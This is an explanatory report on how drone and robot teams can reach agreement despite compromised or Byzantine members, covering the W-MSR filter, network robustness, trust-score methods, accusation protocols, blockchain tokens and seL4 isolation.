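Three generals can't meet both conditions if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the commander ordered a retreat. A can't tell whether B is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The second condition requires A to attack if B is lying, so A must attack whenever the commander says so, whatever B reports. By the same reasoning, B must retreat whenever the commander orders B to retreat. A traitorous commander can then order A to attack and B to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a faulty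 one until Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two versions that match the loyal commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

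The limit also applies to larger groups. If some procedure let six generals withstand two traitors, three generals could each play the part of two and use it to withstand one traitor, which is impossible. In general, withstanding F traitors takes at least 3F + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit holds even when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

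The procedure also requires many messages, because members have to relay what they heard, then relay the relays, and so on for F + 1 rounds. With ten members and three traitors, the last round alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 reports for a single order, although members can combine many of them into one transmission.

#### What signatures change

Signatures make lying much harder. If the commander signs "attack" for A and "retreat" for B, the lieutenants can show each other the signed orders and see that the commander is a traitor. Both then apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating. Three generals are now enough to withstand one traitor, and the signed procedure works for any number of traitors. If the members then vote on what everyone reported, the honest members must still outnumber the F compromised ones. This requires 2F + 1 members, the number Pease and colleagues give as enough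 with signatures.

This works only if each member has its own signing key and others can check its signatures without being able to forge them. MAVLink's shared keys don't meet that requirement.

Jamming also matters because both procedures rely on messages arriving, or on members noticing within a fixed time that a message is missing. Without signatures, a receiver can't distinguish a blocked link from a faulty member, so jamming uses up part of F. If messages are signed, a blocked link only removes a connection from the network, and the loyal members still agree if they can reach one another through loyal members.

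### Dropping the extremes

Relaying every report through the whole team is too slow for values that change constantly, such as a heading. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a much lighter method called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), in which each member uses only what its neighbours send. In each round, every honest member does the following:

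1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to the average of its own value and those that remain.

The average may give some members more weight than others, but equal weights are simplest. The method repairs the earlier example of five robots choosing a meeting point, in which plain averaging let one liar take the group anywhere. Four honest robots start at 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres, and the fifth always reports 100. With F = 1, the first round goes like this:

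| Honest robot at (m) | Values it drops | Values it averages | New position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 100 and 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 and 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 100 and 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

In later rounds the three robots at 12 stay there, and the fourth moves to 11.875, then 11.97, closing three quarters of its remaining gap each time.

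Liars can't pull the group outside its starting range. Only liars report values higher than every honest one, and there are at most F liars, so those values are always among the F highest that a member drops. The same holds for values lower than every honest one. This protection doesn't depend on the network's layout.

A compromised member that stays inside the others' starting range still has some influence. If the fifth robot always reports 13, the others meet at about 12.1, and if it always reports 10, they meet at about 10.9. A compromised member can have more influence in a sparser network. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members and compromised the one with the most links. With plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their starting range and kept them from agreeing. The others did agree under W-MSR, but the compromised member could still have chosen any meeting point within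 the range by starting there and never moving.

The designers also have to choose F before they know how many members an attacker will take. If two robots report 100 and the others drop only one high value, the second 100 stays in every average, and the honest robots end up at 100, just as they did without a filter. An honest drone with a spoofed satellite receiver also counts toward F, because its reports are equally false. A software flaw shared by all members could let an attacker exceed any F the designers choose.

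### Which networks work

A filter can keep a team split even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose eight robots form two groups of four, with one group starting at 10 metres and the other at 20. Each robot hears the other three in its group and one partner in the other group. With F = 1, each robot at 10 drops the single 20 it hears, and each robot at 20 drops the single 10, so no robot ever moves. Plain averaging would have brought all eight together at 15 metres.

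Engineers usually measure how well a network holds together by counting how many members someone would have to remove to break it apart. That count misses the problem here because W-MSR doesn't relay messages along chains of members. It needs some single robot to hear enough values directly from outside its own group, and the count can be high even when no robot does. The count is four out of eight in this example, and five out of eight in a similar case that LeBlanc and colleagues give for F = 2, with two links per robot across the gap.

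#### The definition of robustness

LeBlanc and colleagues captured this with r-robustness, where a member's neighbours are the members it hears:

- A group is r-reachable if at least one of its members has at least r neighbours outside the group.
- A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one of the two groups is r-reachable.

In the example, no robot has two neighbours in the other group, so the network is not 2-robust. With F = 1, a robot may drop one value from the other group, so it needs a second one to be influenced by that group. If nobody attacks, adding a single link between the groups is enough for them to agree. The robots at each end of the link then receive two values from the other group, drop one and use the other, and the rest of their groups follow them.

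But one of those two robots might be the liar. A stricter measure therefore counts how many members have enough outside neighbours. A network is (r, s)-robust if every pair of non-empty groups with no member in common meets at least one of these conditions:

- Every member of the first group has at least r neighbours outside it.
- Every member of the second group has at least r neighbours outside it.
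- The two groups together contain at least s members that each have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

#### What each kind of attacker requires

The condition for W-MSR depends on where the compromised members may be and whether they can tell neighbours different things. For a fixed network, LeBlanc and colleagues give these results, the last of which builds on work by Vaidya and others:

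| Compromised members | What the network needs |
|---|---|
| At most F malicious members in the whole team | It must be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, and this is enough |
| At most F malicious members among any honest member's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is enough; it must be at least (F + 1)-robust |
| Byzantine members, with either limit | The network of honest members alone must be (F + 1)-robust, and this is enough |

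The second row allows many more compromised members in total, provided they are spread out. The figure 2F + 1 allows for F false reports and F discarded ones. Suppose a group is stuck at a high value and one of its honest members hears from 2F + 1 members outside the group with lower values. Up to F of those may be compromised, which leaves at least F + 1 honest reports. The member discards at most F values from below, so at least one honest outside report remains and lowers its value. For every F there is a 2F-robust network that fails, so a lower figure isn't always enough.

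These conditions also set the smallest possible team. The most robust network is one in which every member hears every other, and with n members it is r-robust up to r = n/2, rounded up. Withstanding F malicious members therefore takes a team of at least 2F + 1. For Byzantine members, *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (Yuan and Ishii, 2024) shows that the minimum is 3F + 1, as in the generals problem, because the n − F members left after removing the Byzantine ones must still be (F + 1)-robust.

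In a team of three robots with F = 1, two honest robots stand at 10 and 13 metres and the third lies. If the liar has to broadcast one value to both, say 12, the first robot drops 13 and moves to 11, the second drops 10 and moves to 12.5, and they keep closing in on 12. A Byzantine liar can send different values, telling the first robot 10 and the second 13. Each honest robot then drops the other's report, averages its own position with the liar's identical value, and stays where it is. A team that broadcasts everything on a shared channel can therefore withstand the same number of liars with fewer members than a team that uses separate links, as long as the attacker can't aim different signals at different neighbours.

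### What robustness costs

Robust networks need many links. To withstand a total of F malicious members, each member must receive messages from at least 2F others, and even that doesn't guarantee robustness. More links mean more radio traffic, which uses bandwidth and gives an enemy more to detect. Members may need fewer links if they have evidence for judging which neighbours to trust.

Checking a network is also difficult, because the definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups of members. Eleven members form 86,526 such pairs, and forty form about six billion billion. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to check an arbitrary network. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, describe the computation as NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for all large networks.

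A designer can avoid checking a network's robustness by building it up from a small robust one. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an (F + 1, F + 1)-robust network stays that robust if each new member hears at least 2F + 1 existing members. For F = 3, a designer could start with seven members that all hear one another and let each new member listen to any seven already in the team. This suits a team whose links don't change. If jamming cuts up to k of each member's incoming links, r may fall by k, and a network that was only just robust enough then loses its guarantee.

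### Relaying to save links

Members can make up for missing links by relaying their neighbours' values. Yuan and Ishii extended W-MSR so that each member receives values from several hops away, along with the path each value took. Because one compromised member can alter every value it relays, dropping F values is no longer enough. Each member instead works down from the highest value, dropping messages for as long as F members could have tampered with all of them. It then does the same from the lowest value up.

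Yuan and Ishii simulated a network of seven members, one of them Byzantine and sending a different value to each of its six neighbours. The honest members never agreed when they used only direct messages, but did agree when messages could travel two hops. An older method, in which every value floods the entire network, would have needed paths of up to six hops. Two hops were also enough in a network of 17 with two Byzantine members, even though some members had fewer than the five neighbours the flooding method would have required. Fewer neighbours were enough because the two Byzantine members were far apart and false values could travel no further than the two-hop relay range.

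Relays reduce the number of links a team needs, but the team still needs at least 3F + 1 members. Even with unlimited relaying, the network must be connected well enough that splitting it would require removing at least 2F + 1 members. Each member also has to know the layout of the network within relay range. Yuan and Ishii assume that this layout is fixed. Their proof also assumes that compromised members can't falsify the recorded path of a message, which they argue other members could easily detect. Their method tolerates late messages, which slowed agreement in the simulations but didn't prevent it. For drones that constantly change neighbours, keeping the layout up to date may be harder than the filtering.

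### Teams that move

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR still works when the network is robust only some of the time, as long as the gaps between those times are limited in length. In their simulation, about half the links were missing in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest members still reached agreement, but more slowly.

Agreement is harder to maintain in a flock, because its members can use the filter to agree on a heading and then move apart until the network no longer supports agreement. Lee and Panagou review earlier ways of preventing this. Some keep the robots in a fixed arrangement known to be robust, which is impractical in a narrow or cluttered space. Others let the arrangement change but require each robot to know the state of the whole network, which it has to get from neighbours that may send false information.

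Their own method gives each robot a rule it can follow locally. Honest robots are certain to agree under W-MSR, despite F malicious members, if each keeps at least this many neighbours:

F + ⌊n/2⌋

Here ⌊n/2⌋ is half the number of robots in the team, rounded down. Of any two separate groups, the smaller contains at most ⌊n/2⌋ robots, so a robot in it has at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 neighbours inside the group. If that robot has F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours in total, at least F + 1 are outside the group, which is one more than the filter can drop from either end. A robot can count its neighbours without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

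A controller then adjusts each robot's motion as little as possible while keeping it above that number and clear of collisions. Lee and Panagou simulated 11 robots, two of them malicious, so each honest robot needed seven neighbours. The robots were instructed to move in four different directions, which would have broken the network. With the controller, they spread out only as far as the limit allowed, and the honest robots reached agreement.

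The malicious robots could still influence where the others went. Each robot shares a figure for how well connected it is. When the malicious robots understated theirs, the others stayed close to support them and the team bunched up. When the malicious robots overstated it, the team spread wider and one of them fell below seven neighbours, but the honest robots kept at least seven. The proof covers only lies that shift this figure by a constant amount. It also assumes that malicious robots move normally, so it doesn't cover one that rams a neighbour or deliberately flies off.

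Because the rule is simple, it requires many links in a large team. With 40 robots and F = 3, every honest robot needs 23 neighbours, although carefully chosen links can give the same protection with far fewer. A search team covering a wide area could rarely keep more than half its members within radio range of each one. The simulated robots faced the same conflict on a small scale, and they kept their agreement by abandoning the directions they were ordered to follow.

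### Liars and jamming together

An attacker with a compromised member may also have a jammer. If members treat a missing report as zero, jamming a few honest neighbours creates more false values than F allows for. In *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (Chen, Wen and Li, 2025), each member instead reuses the last value it received over a blocked link. This value is out of date, but if it came from an honest member, it was genuine when it was sent.

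Their method also handles positions in two or three dimensions, where filtering each coordinate separately can let the meeting point fall outside the region between the honest robots. Suppose three honest robots stand at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Filtering the coordinates separately keeps the meeting point inside a square, but that square includes (10, 10), which is well outside the triangle between the robots. That point may be unsafe if the robots chose their positions to avoid a hazard.

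To stay inside the triangle, a member looks for a point that would lie among its neighbours' positions no matter which F neighbours it ignored. One of those choices ignores every compromised neighbour, so the point must lie among honest positions. This method needs more neighbours and a more robust network than W-MSR needs for a single number. In d dimensions, each member has to hear from at least (d + 1)F + 1 others, which in three-dimensional space is five for F = 1 and nine for F = 2.

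The guarantee holds only if the jamming leaves enough gaps. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker blocks links for less than a fixed share of the time over a long period, because a jammer has limited energy. But a jammer powered by a generator on a truck may not run out of energy during a mission that lasts minutes. The proof is also less settled than the older results, because a journal rejected an earlier version in 2024, though it encouraged the researchers to revise and resubmit it.

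### Agreement on a wrong answer

W-MSR guarantees that honest members approach a common value between the lowest and highest they started with, but not that this value is right. Lamport and colleagues made the same point about their solution to the Byzantine generals problem. If a faulty sensor produces a meaningless reading, the procedure can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. Similarly, if a spoofer shifts every drone's satellite position 50 metres east, the group agrees on a meeting point 50 metres from where it should be, even though no member is lying.

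The filter can also discard a correct report. Suppose four drones estimate from old data that a target is 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres along a road. A fifth drone, the only one that can see the target, correctly reports 100. With F = 1, the four drop that report just as they dropped the false one. The fifth drone follows the same rules, so it drops the 10 and averages the rest with its own value, which moves its estimate to 34 metres. Its next update moves it to 17.5. All five settle on 12 metres, 88 metres from the target.

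## How can members tell which of them is compromised?

The W-MSR filter limits a compromised member's influence without identifying that member. If the others could identify it, they could ignore its reports and would need fewer links. To identify it, they can examine the radio signal that carries its messages, compare its reports with their own observations, or penalize it for reports that turn out to be wrong. All these methods sometimes flag an uncompromised member, and these errors add up quickly in a large team.

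### Why a good detector expels innocent members

Suppose a force has 50 members, one of them compromised. Its detector flags 95% of compromised members and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On average, one check of the whole force produces:

true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms: 49 × 0.02 = 0.98

If the force expels every member the detector flags, about half of those expelled will be honest. The detector is rarely wrong about any one honest member, but it checks 49 of them and only one compromised member. If ten of the 50 were compromised, the same detector would produce 9.5 true alarms and 0.8 false ones, and only 8% of those expelled would be honest. If none were compromised, every expulsion would be a mistake, and each check would produce one on average. Most missions probably have no compromised members, so crews may learn to ignore the alarm before a real compromise occurs.

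Repeating the check can help or do great harm, depending on what the force does with the results. The table assumes that the errors in each check are independent.

| Rule for expelling a member | True alarms | False alarms | Share of those expelled who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in a single check | 0.95 | 0.98 | 51% |
| Flagged in both of two checks | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Flagged in at least two of three | 0.99 | 0.06 | 6% |
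| Flagged at least once in 60 | 1.00 | 34.4 | 97% |

A force that checks its members every minute and expels them on the first alarm would lose about 34 honest members in an hour. Requiring a second alarm would prevent most of these expulsions, but only if errors are independent from one check to the next. A drone with a badly calibrated compass, for example, will look suspicious every time. If the same 2% of honest members fail every check, a second check removes none of the false alarms.

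### Evidence from the radio signal

A machine that uses captured keys to pose as several drones can produce valid signatures, but it sends every message from the same antenna. Radio waves reach a receiver both directly and by bouncing off the ground and nearby objects, so the transmitter's position affects how much signal arrives from each direction. If messages from two supposed drones keep arriving with the same directional pattern, one machine is probably sending both.

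A receiver normally needs several antennas to measure a signal's direction, which makes it bulky for a small robot. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) describes how a robot can imitate an antenna array by making small movements, such as spinning in place, and combining what it receives at each angle. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) proposes fitting robots with tags that reflect an incoming signal one after another, which produces a pattern unique to the transmitter's location.

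Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, tested the directional method with quadcopters that served ground robots, using commercial Wi-Fi radios. The quadcopters position themselves to cover their clients, so an attacker who invents clients can draw them to the wrong place. The system detected more than 96% of spoofers and did not require distributing cryptographic keys. An operator would also need to know how often it flagged genuine clients, because in a large team the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

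The direction of a signal can also expose a false position, because a drone that claims to be north of the receiver shouldn't be transmitting from the east. But if a compromised member uses only its own name, reports its true position and lies about what its camera sees, its signal is genuine. Honest drones that fly close together may also look like a single transmitter. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that noise makes guarantees from radio evidence probabilistic, and offers a method based on digital signatures that gives deterministic guarantees against copied identities. Those guarantees don't cover a member whose key the attacker holds.

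#### Adding up uncertain scores

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, worked out how a team can act on evidence this uncertain. Each message from a neighbour gets a trust score, α, between 0 and 1. A score above ½ suggests an honest sender and a score below ½ suggests a malicious one, but any single score may be wrong. Each robot therefore keeps a running total for every neighbour:

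trust total = sum of (α − ½) over all messages so far

A member includes a neighbour in its average only while that neighbour's total is zero or more. If honest neighbours' scores average ½ + d, the chance of wrongly excluding one after n messages is at most e^(−2nd²). If d is halved, a member needs four times as many messages to reach the same bound.

In Yemini and colleagues' noisiest simulated case, honest neighbours' scores averaged 0.55 and were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.85. A single score would misjudge an honest neighbour about 42% of the time. The running total would be wrong about 7% of the time after 25 messages and 0.2% after 100, because the random errors increasingly cancel out.

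The simulated team had 15 honest robots and up to 30 malicious ones, each with a link to every honest robot. The honest robots collected scores for a set number of rounds before they began averaging. When the honest robots waited 150 rounds, the malicious ones had a negligible effect, even when they outnumbered the honest ones two to one. Methods that use only the values members send could have guaranteed protection against at most two malicious robots in that network.

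The simulation drew its scores at random, with independent errors, instead of measuring real signals. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not be independent if the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still. Ground robots waiting at their posts could be nearly that still, and more messages would then add little new evidence.

#### Trusting neighbours gradually

A team that waits 150 rounds before it starts to coordinate may lose valuable time. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let the robots start at once but rely on one another only a little at first. In each round t, every honest robot applies this rule:

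new value = λₜ × own starting value + (1 − λₜ) × average of its own and its trusted neighbours' current values

The robot uses the same running totals to decide which robots to trust. The number λₜ starts just below 1 and shrinks towards 0, for example as 0.9 × e^(−γt), where γ sets how fast it shrinks. In the meeting-point example, plain averaging moved the honest robot from 10 metres to 29.2 in the first round. With λₜ at 0.9, it would move only to 11.92, even if it wrongly trusted the compromised robot. By the time λₜ is small, the honest robot has probably identified the compromised one and stopped using its values.

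Ballotta and colleagues proved that the honest robots will agree, with probability 1, under these assumptions:

- The honest robots have enough links among themselves to agree when nobody attacks.
- The trust scores are independent and right on average, and attackers can't alter the scores of their own transmissions.
- The set of malicious robots never changes, and they report only values within a known range.
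- All robots use the same λₜ, which eventually falls to zero.

The proof doesn't require r-robustness or limit the number of malicious robots. But it doesn't guarantee that the robots settle on exactly the value they would have reached without an attack, because they may trust some attackers in the early rounds.

To test the rule, Ballotta and colleagues simulated two columns of ten vehicles that had to merge and agree on a common speed. Ten malicious vehicles always reported the maximum speed, 40. Each honest vehicle had links to two honest vehicles and two malicious ones, and losing any link between honest vehicles would have split them into two groups. The trust scores were wrong for about 35% of honest messages and 40% of malicious ones.

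The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted a run as failed if the vehicles were still more than 0.1 from the correct speed after 1,200 rounds. They compared their gradual-trust rule with the waiting method, using settings that made the two fail about equally often. With a wait of 200 rounds, the vehicles ended an average of 0.14 from the correct speed, compared with 0.027 under gradual trust. Gradual trust did better in this comparison because its failures were much milder, with an average error of 0.58 in failed runs, compared with 4.1 for the waiting method.

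The designer still has to choose how fast λ shrinks. If it shrinks quickly, the robots rely on neighbours they haven't yet judged correctly, and if it shrinks slowly, they take a long time to agree. The best rate depends on how long the robots take to identify the attackers, which nobody knows beforehand. Letting each robot set its own λ doesn't solve this, because the team may then settle on the wrong value even without an attacker. Handling delayed or lost messages and changing links, which are common among drones, needs further design work.

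### Members watching one another

A genuine radio signal can carry a false report, but another member may be able to detect it. In the simplest check, a drone compares the position its neighbour reports with where its own camera or radar places that neighbour. If the two positions are 30 metres apart, the neighbour may be compromised and sending false positions, its satellite receiver may be spoofed, or the drone's own sensor may be faulty. Other members have more difficulty judging a reported mismatch, because the drone that reported it may be the compromised one.

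Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, built a protocol around this uncertainty. Its main example is a group of robots following a moving target that only a few of them can see at a time. A robot accuses another of making a false report in any of these cases:

- The report arrived sooner than the network could have carried it from the claimed location.
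- The robot is close enough to the claimed location to see the target there, but doesn't.
- The robot sees the target somewhere it could not have reached since the report.
- Two reports from the same observer would require the target to move faster than it can.

The accuser signs its accusation, and the other robots pass it on until every robot has it. Honest robots are assumed never to accuse one another, so in every accusation the accuser, the accused or both are compromised. Each robot then forms as many accuser-and-accused pairs as it can without using any robot twice, and blocks both robots in every pair. All honest robots run the same procedure on the same accusations, so they arrive at the same blocklist.

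#### How pairing limits false accusations

A compromised robot can accuse every other robot, but it can belong to only one pair, so at most one honest robot is blocked along with it. B compromised robots can therefore get at most B honest ones blocked. In the force of 50 with one compromised member, the attacker could get at most one honest member blocked, however many accusations it sent.

Wardega and colleagues illustrate the procedure with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, of which robots 1 and 6 are compromised. Robot 0 accuses robot 1, robot 5 accuses robot 6, and robot 3, the only one that can see the target, accuses both. The software pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 6, and blocks all four. Robots 2, 4 and 5 remain trusted. Robots 0 and 3, which are honest, still follow the target and forward other robots' messages, but the rest ignore their sightings, so the group loses its only view of the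 target.

To be sure of blocking every compromised robot, the group must meet two requirements. For any set of compromised robots, the number of honest robots that have exchanged accusations with its members must be at least the size of the set. The network must also keep passing messages even if all the compromised robots refuse to forward them. In return, the team doesn't need to know the number of attackers in advance, and a report from one trusted observer is enough to redirect everyone. Under W-MSR, more than F honest robots would have to see the target for themselves.

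Wardega and colleagues simulated 200 honest robots and 100 compromised ones, which were spread evenly through the area and constantly reported false sightings of a target. Within about 400 time steps, the honest robots had blocked all 100 and were following the target with almost no error, though the blocking may also have silenced as many as 100 honest robots. In a second task, 45 compromised robots sent false clock readings to 100 honest ones. The false readings repeatedly pushed clocks 1,000 steps ahead until the honest robots had blocked all 45, again after about 400 steps. A team that can't survive such errors briefly needs another defence until the blocklist is complete.

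#### When honest members accuse one another

The limit on false accusations disappears if honest robots make mistakes. For example, a drone with a fogged lens could fly past the target without seeing it and accuse the drone that had reported it correctly. If each honest member of the 50-strong force checked ten others and wrongly accused 2% of them, one round of checks would produce about ten false accusations, and pairing could block up to 20 honest members. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

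An attacker could also trick members into accusing an honest drone by spoofing its satellite navigation signal, so that the position it announces differs from the one its neighbours observe. When positions don't match, members should therefore distrust the announced position before concluding that the drone is compromised.

Mutual observation also works only if another member is in a position to check a report. A search team spreads out to avoid looking at the same ground twice, so often only one member can see a given place. If a compromised member reports that its sector is empty, there may be no other member nearby to contradict it.

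#### Expelling members without splitting the team

Members can also check one another's calculations. In Gao, Wang and colleagues' *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), each member sends its current value along with the values it received in the previous round. Its neighbours repeat the calculation and isolate the member if the result doesn't match. This check catches a member that departs from the agreed procedure, but not one that follows it from a false starting value. The method assumes that nobody attacks at the start.

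Correctly expelling a compromised drone can also damage a team. If the drone was relaying messages between two halves of the group, removing it leaves them unable to coordinate, and an attacker who knows the network's layout can target such drones. In Gao and colleagues' method, the remaining members therefore choose new neighbours from a list of possible links. If the initial list was robust enough, the honest members can always reconnect, and each may need to listen to only one neighbour. Listening to only one neighbour reduces radio traffic but makes the team depend heavily on its detector. The evidence for the method so far is a proof and a numerical example.

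### Making influence costly

A team can also limit how often a member may send reports, and let it earn the right to send them by agreeing with everyone else's. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested this with up to 24 small wheeled robots on a floor of black and white tiles. The robots had to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 25%.

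The robots kept their accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that each robot stores and that changes only when a majority agrees. A program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, charged 40 tokens for each estimate a robot sent. Once the contract had received as many estimates as there were robots, it rejected any that differed from the current group estimate by more than 20 percentage points and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates were accepted got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the others had lost. With 16 robots and three rejected estimates, for example, 13 robots would share 120 tokens and gain about 9.2 each.

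Every robot also received 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where a block is one addition to the record. This allowance let all robots take part at the beginning but soon became infrequent. By block 512, which takes at least two hours to reach, a robot had received 200 tokens in allowances. If the contract rejected everything the robot sent, those tokens would be enough for only five estimates.

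In the main experiment, up to nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) were Byzantine and always reported that no tiles were white. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of 15 correct reports and nine zeros would be about 15.6%, an error of more than nine points. The real robots completed five runs at each setting. In simulations of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points. The group took longer to agree when more robots were Byzantine, because the contract received fewer valid estimates.

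Compromised robots whose false reports stay within the limit keep their tokens. If three of the 24 robots always reported 6%, the average would settle at about 22.6%, and the contract would keep accepting and rewarding their reports. An error of 2.4 points does little harm in a tile count, but drones that avoid one another by a few metres would need a much tighter limit. Strobel and colleagues also note that compromised robots could watch the others' estimates and slowly pull the average in one direction, and suggest making every robot commit to an encrypted fingerprint of its estimate before any robot reveals its own.

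The contract rewards agreement, which isn't always the same as accuracy. In one long simulation, two honest robots sent poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and earned substantially less than the other honest robots from then on. Similarly, if only one drone could see a target, the contract would charge it for contradicting the majority.

The blockchain's record is no longer trustworthy if an attacker controls more than half the robots, and an attacker who cuts the network into pieces may gain a majority in one piece. New blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers at least 300 metres between blocks. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving time-critical decisions to the individual robots. The computing load is less of an obstacle, since the software used about a quarter of the processor on each robot's small, cheap computer.

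### Attackers who behave well until it matters

A compromised member that behaves well at first can stay trusted for some time after it starts sending malicious messages. In the simulations by Yemini and colleagues, well-behaved messages score 0.55 on average and malicious ones 0.45. With those scores, a member that behaves well for 1,000 messages builds up a trust total of about 50. It can then send about 1,000 malicious messages before its total falls below zero. In the meeting-point example, a liar needed only 21 rounds to bring the honest robots within a metre of its chosen point.

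The attacker can also mix good and bad messages. If fewer than half are malicious, its trust total still rises on average, and the other robots may never exclude it. In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025) have each robot compare its neighbours with the one it trusts most. If a neighbour attacks in one message out of ten, its total still rises but falls steadily further behind that of an honest neighbour. The robot excludes a neighbour when the gap exceeds a threshold that changes over time.

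Akgün and colleagues proved that robots using this method eventually classify all their neighbours correctly, even if attackers adjust their behaviour in response to their own past attacks. The lower the attackers' minimum rate of misbehaviour, the longer the robots need to distinguish attacks from noise. The proof does not cover a member that attacks only once.

Robots could limit stored-up trust by counting only recent messages, but each decision would then rest on less evidence. With the noisiest scores above, a robot that counts the last 100 messages would wrongly distrust an honest neighbour about 0.2% of the time, but a sleeper could send about 50 malicious messages before its total turned negative. Counting only the last 25 would reduce that to about 13 messages but raise the error rate to 7%, leaving three or four of 49 honest members under suspicion at any moment. In 13 rounds, the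 liar in the meeting-point example could still bring the others within five metres of its target.

The token system handles accumulated trust better, because a robot's estimates must fall within the limit however many tokens it has. Extra tokens only let it send more estimates, though it could use them to send several biased ones in quick succession.

A patient attacker may need only one false report, such as "no civilians in this area", sent just before a strike. Until then, the compromised member's signal, movements and reports can all be genuine, so the other members can't detect the compromise from these. But its software may already have changed, and attestation, which checks the software, could reveal that before the member sends the false report.

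## Can a member be built so that a break-in does not take it over?

Besides using attestation to reveal a break-in, designers can build a member so that an attacker who controls one part of it can't reach the others. The best evidence comes from a US military research programme in which professional hackers started with full control of a helicopter's camera software and still couldn't change how the helicopter flew. Such a member can still mislead its team, because its uncompromised parts may pass on false data from the compromised one.

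### Keeping the parts separate

A drone's camera and radio software is often larger than the code that keeps it in the air, and more likely to contain flaws. If all the software runs as one system, a flaw in any part can expose the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers got into an unprotected quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its command link and flew it back to their own base.

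Isolation keeps a break-in to one part of a member from taking over the rest by giving each part its own memory and a fixed set of permissions. The kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices, enforces these limits. Linux's kernel has millions of lines of code, so it probably contains flaws. A microkernel does only the few jobs that need full control of the computer and leaves the rest to separate programs. seL4, the leading microkernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, has about 10,000 lines.

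Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and specifies what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs can't forge them. If the camera software tries to write to memory it has no capability for, the processor blocks the attempt.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers divided a quadcopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs a separate flight computer.

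| Part | What it can reach | What an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and Wi-Fi software, running on Linux | A message channel to the encryption part | Stop or falsify the video |
| Radio software | Encrypted messages | Block messages, or alter them so that they fail the check |
| Encryption part, which holds the keys | The radio, the camera channel and the link to the flight computer | Send orders to the flight computer |

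The security of the flight computer depends mostly on the encryption part, which is small enough for engineers to examine closely.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4's developers wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do, then proved that its C code never does anything else. They also proved that no program can gain more authority than the designers' access policy gives it, or change data without permission. With stricter settings, no program can learn another's data without permission either. A computer checked every step. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, put the original effort at about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof.

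The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. Proofcraft (2026), the company that extends them, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June it proved the correctness of a version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, but so far only on RISC-V processors.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the proofs depend. The right-hand column gives an example of what could go wrong if each one fails.

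| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level Arm code are correct | An error on entering or leaving the kernel breaks the separation |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Programs start with the wrong permissions |
| The hardware works and nobody has tampered with it | An enemy holding the machine changes its memory directly |
| Devices that access memory directly behave properly | A faulty or compromised radio chip overwrites the kernel |
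| The hardware model includes every way that information can leak (confidentiality only) | One program infers another's key from how long its work takes |

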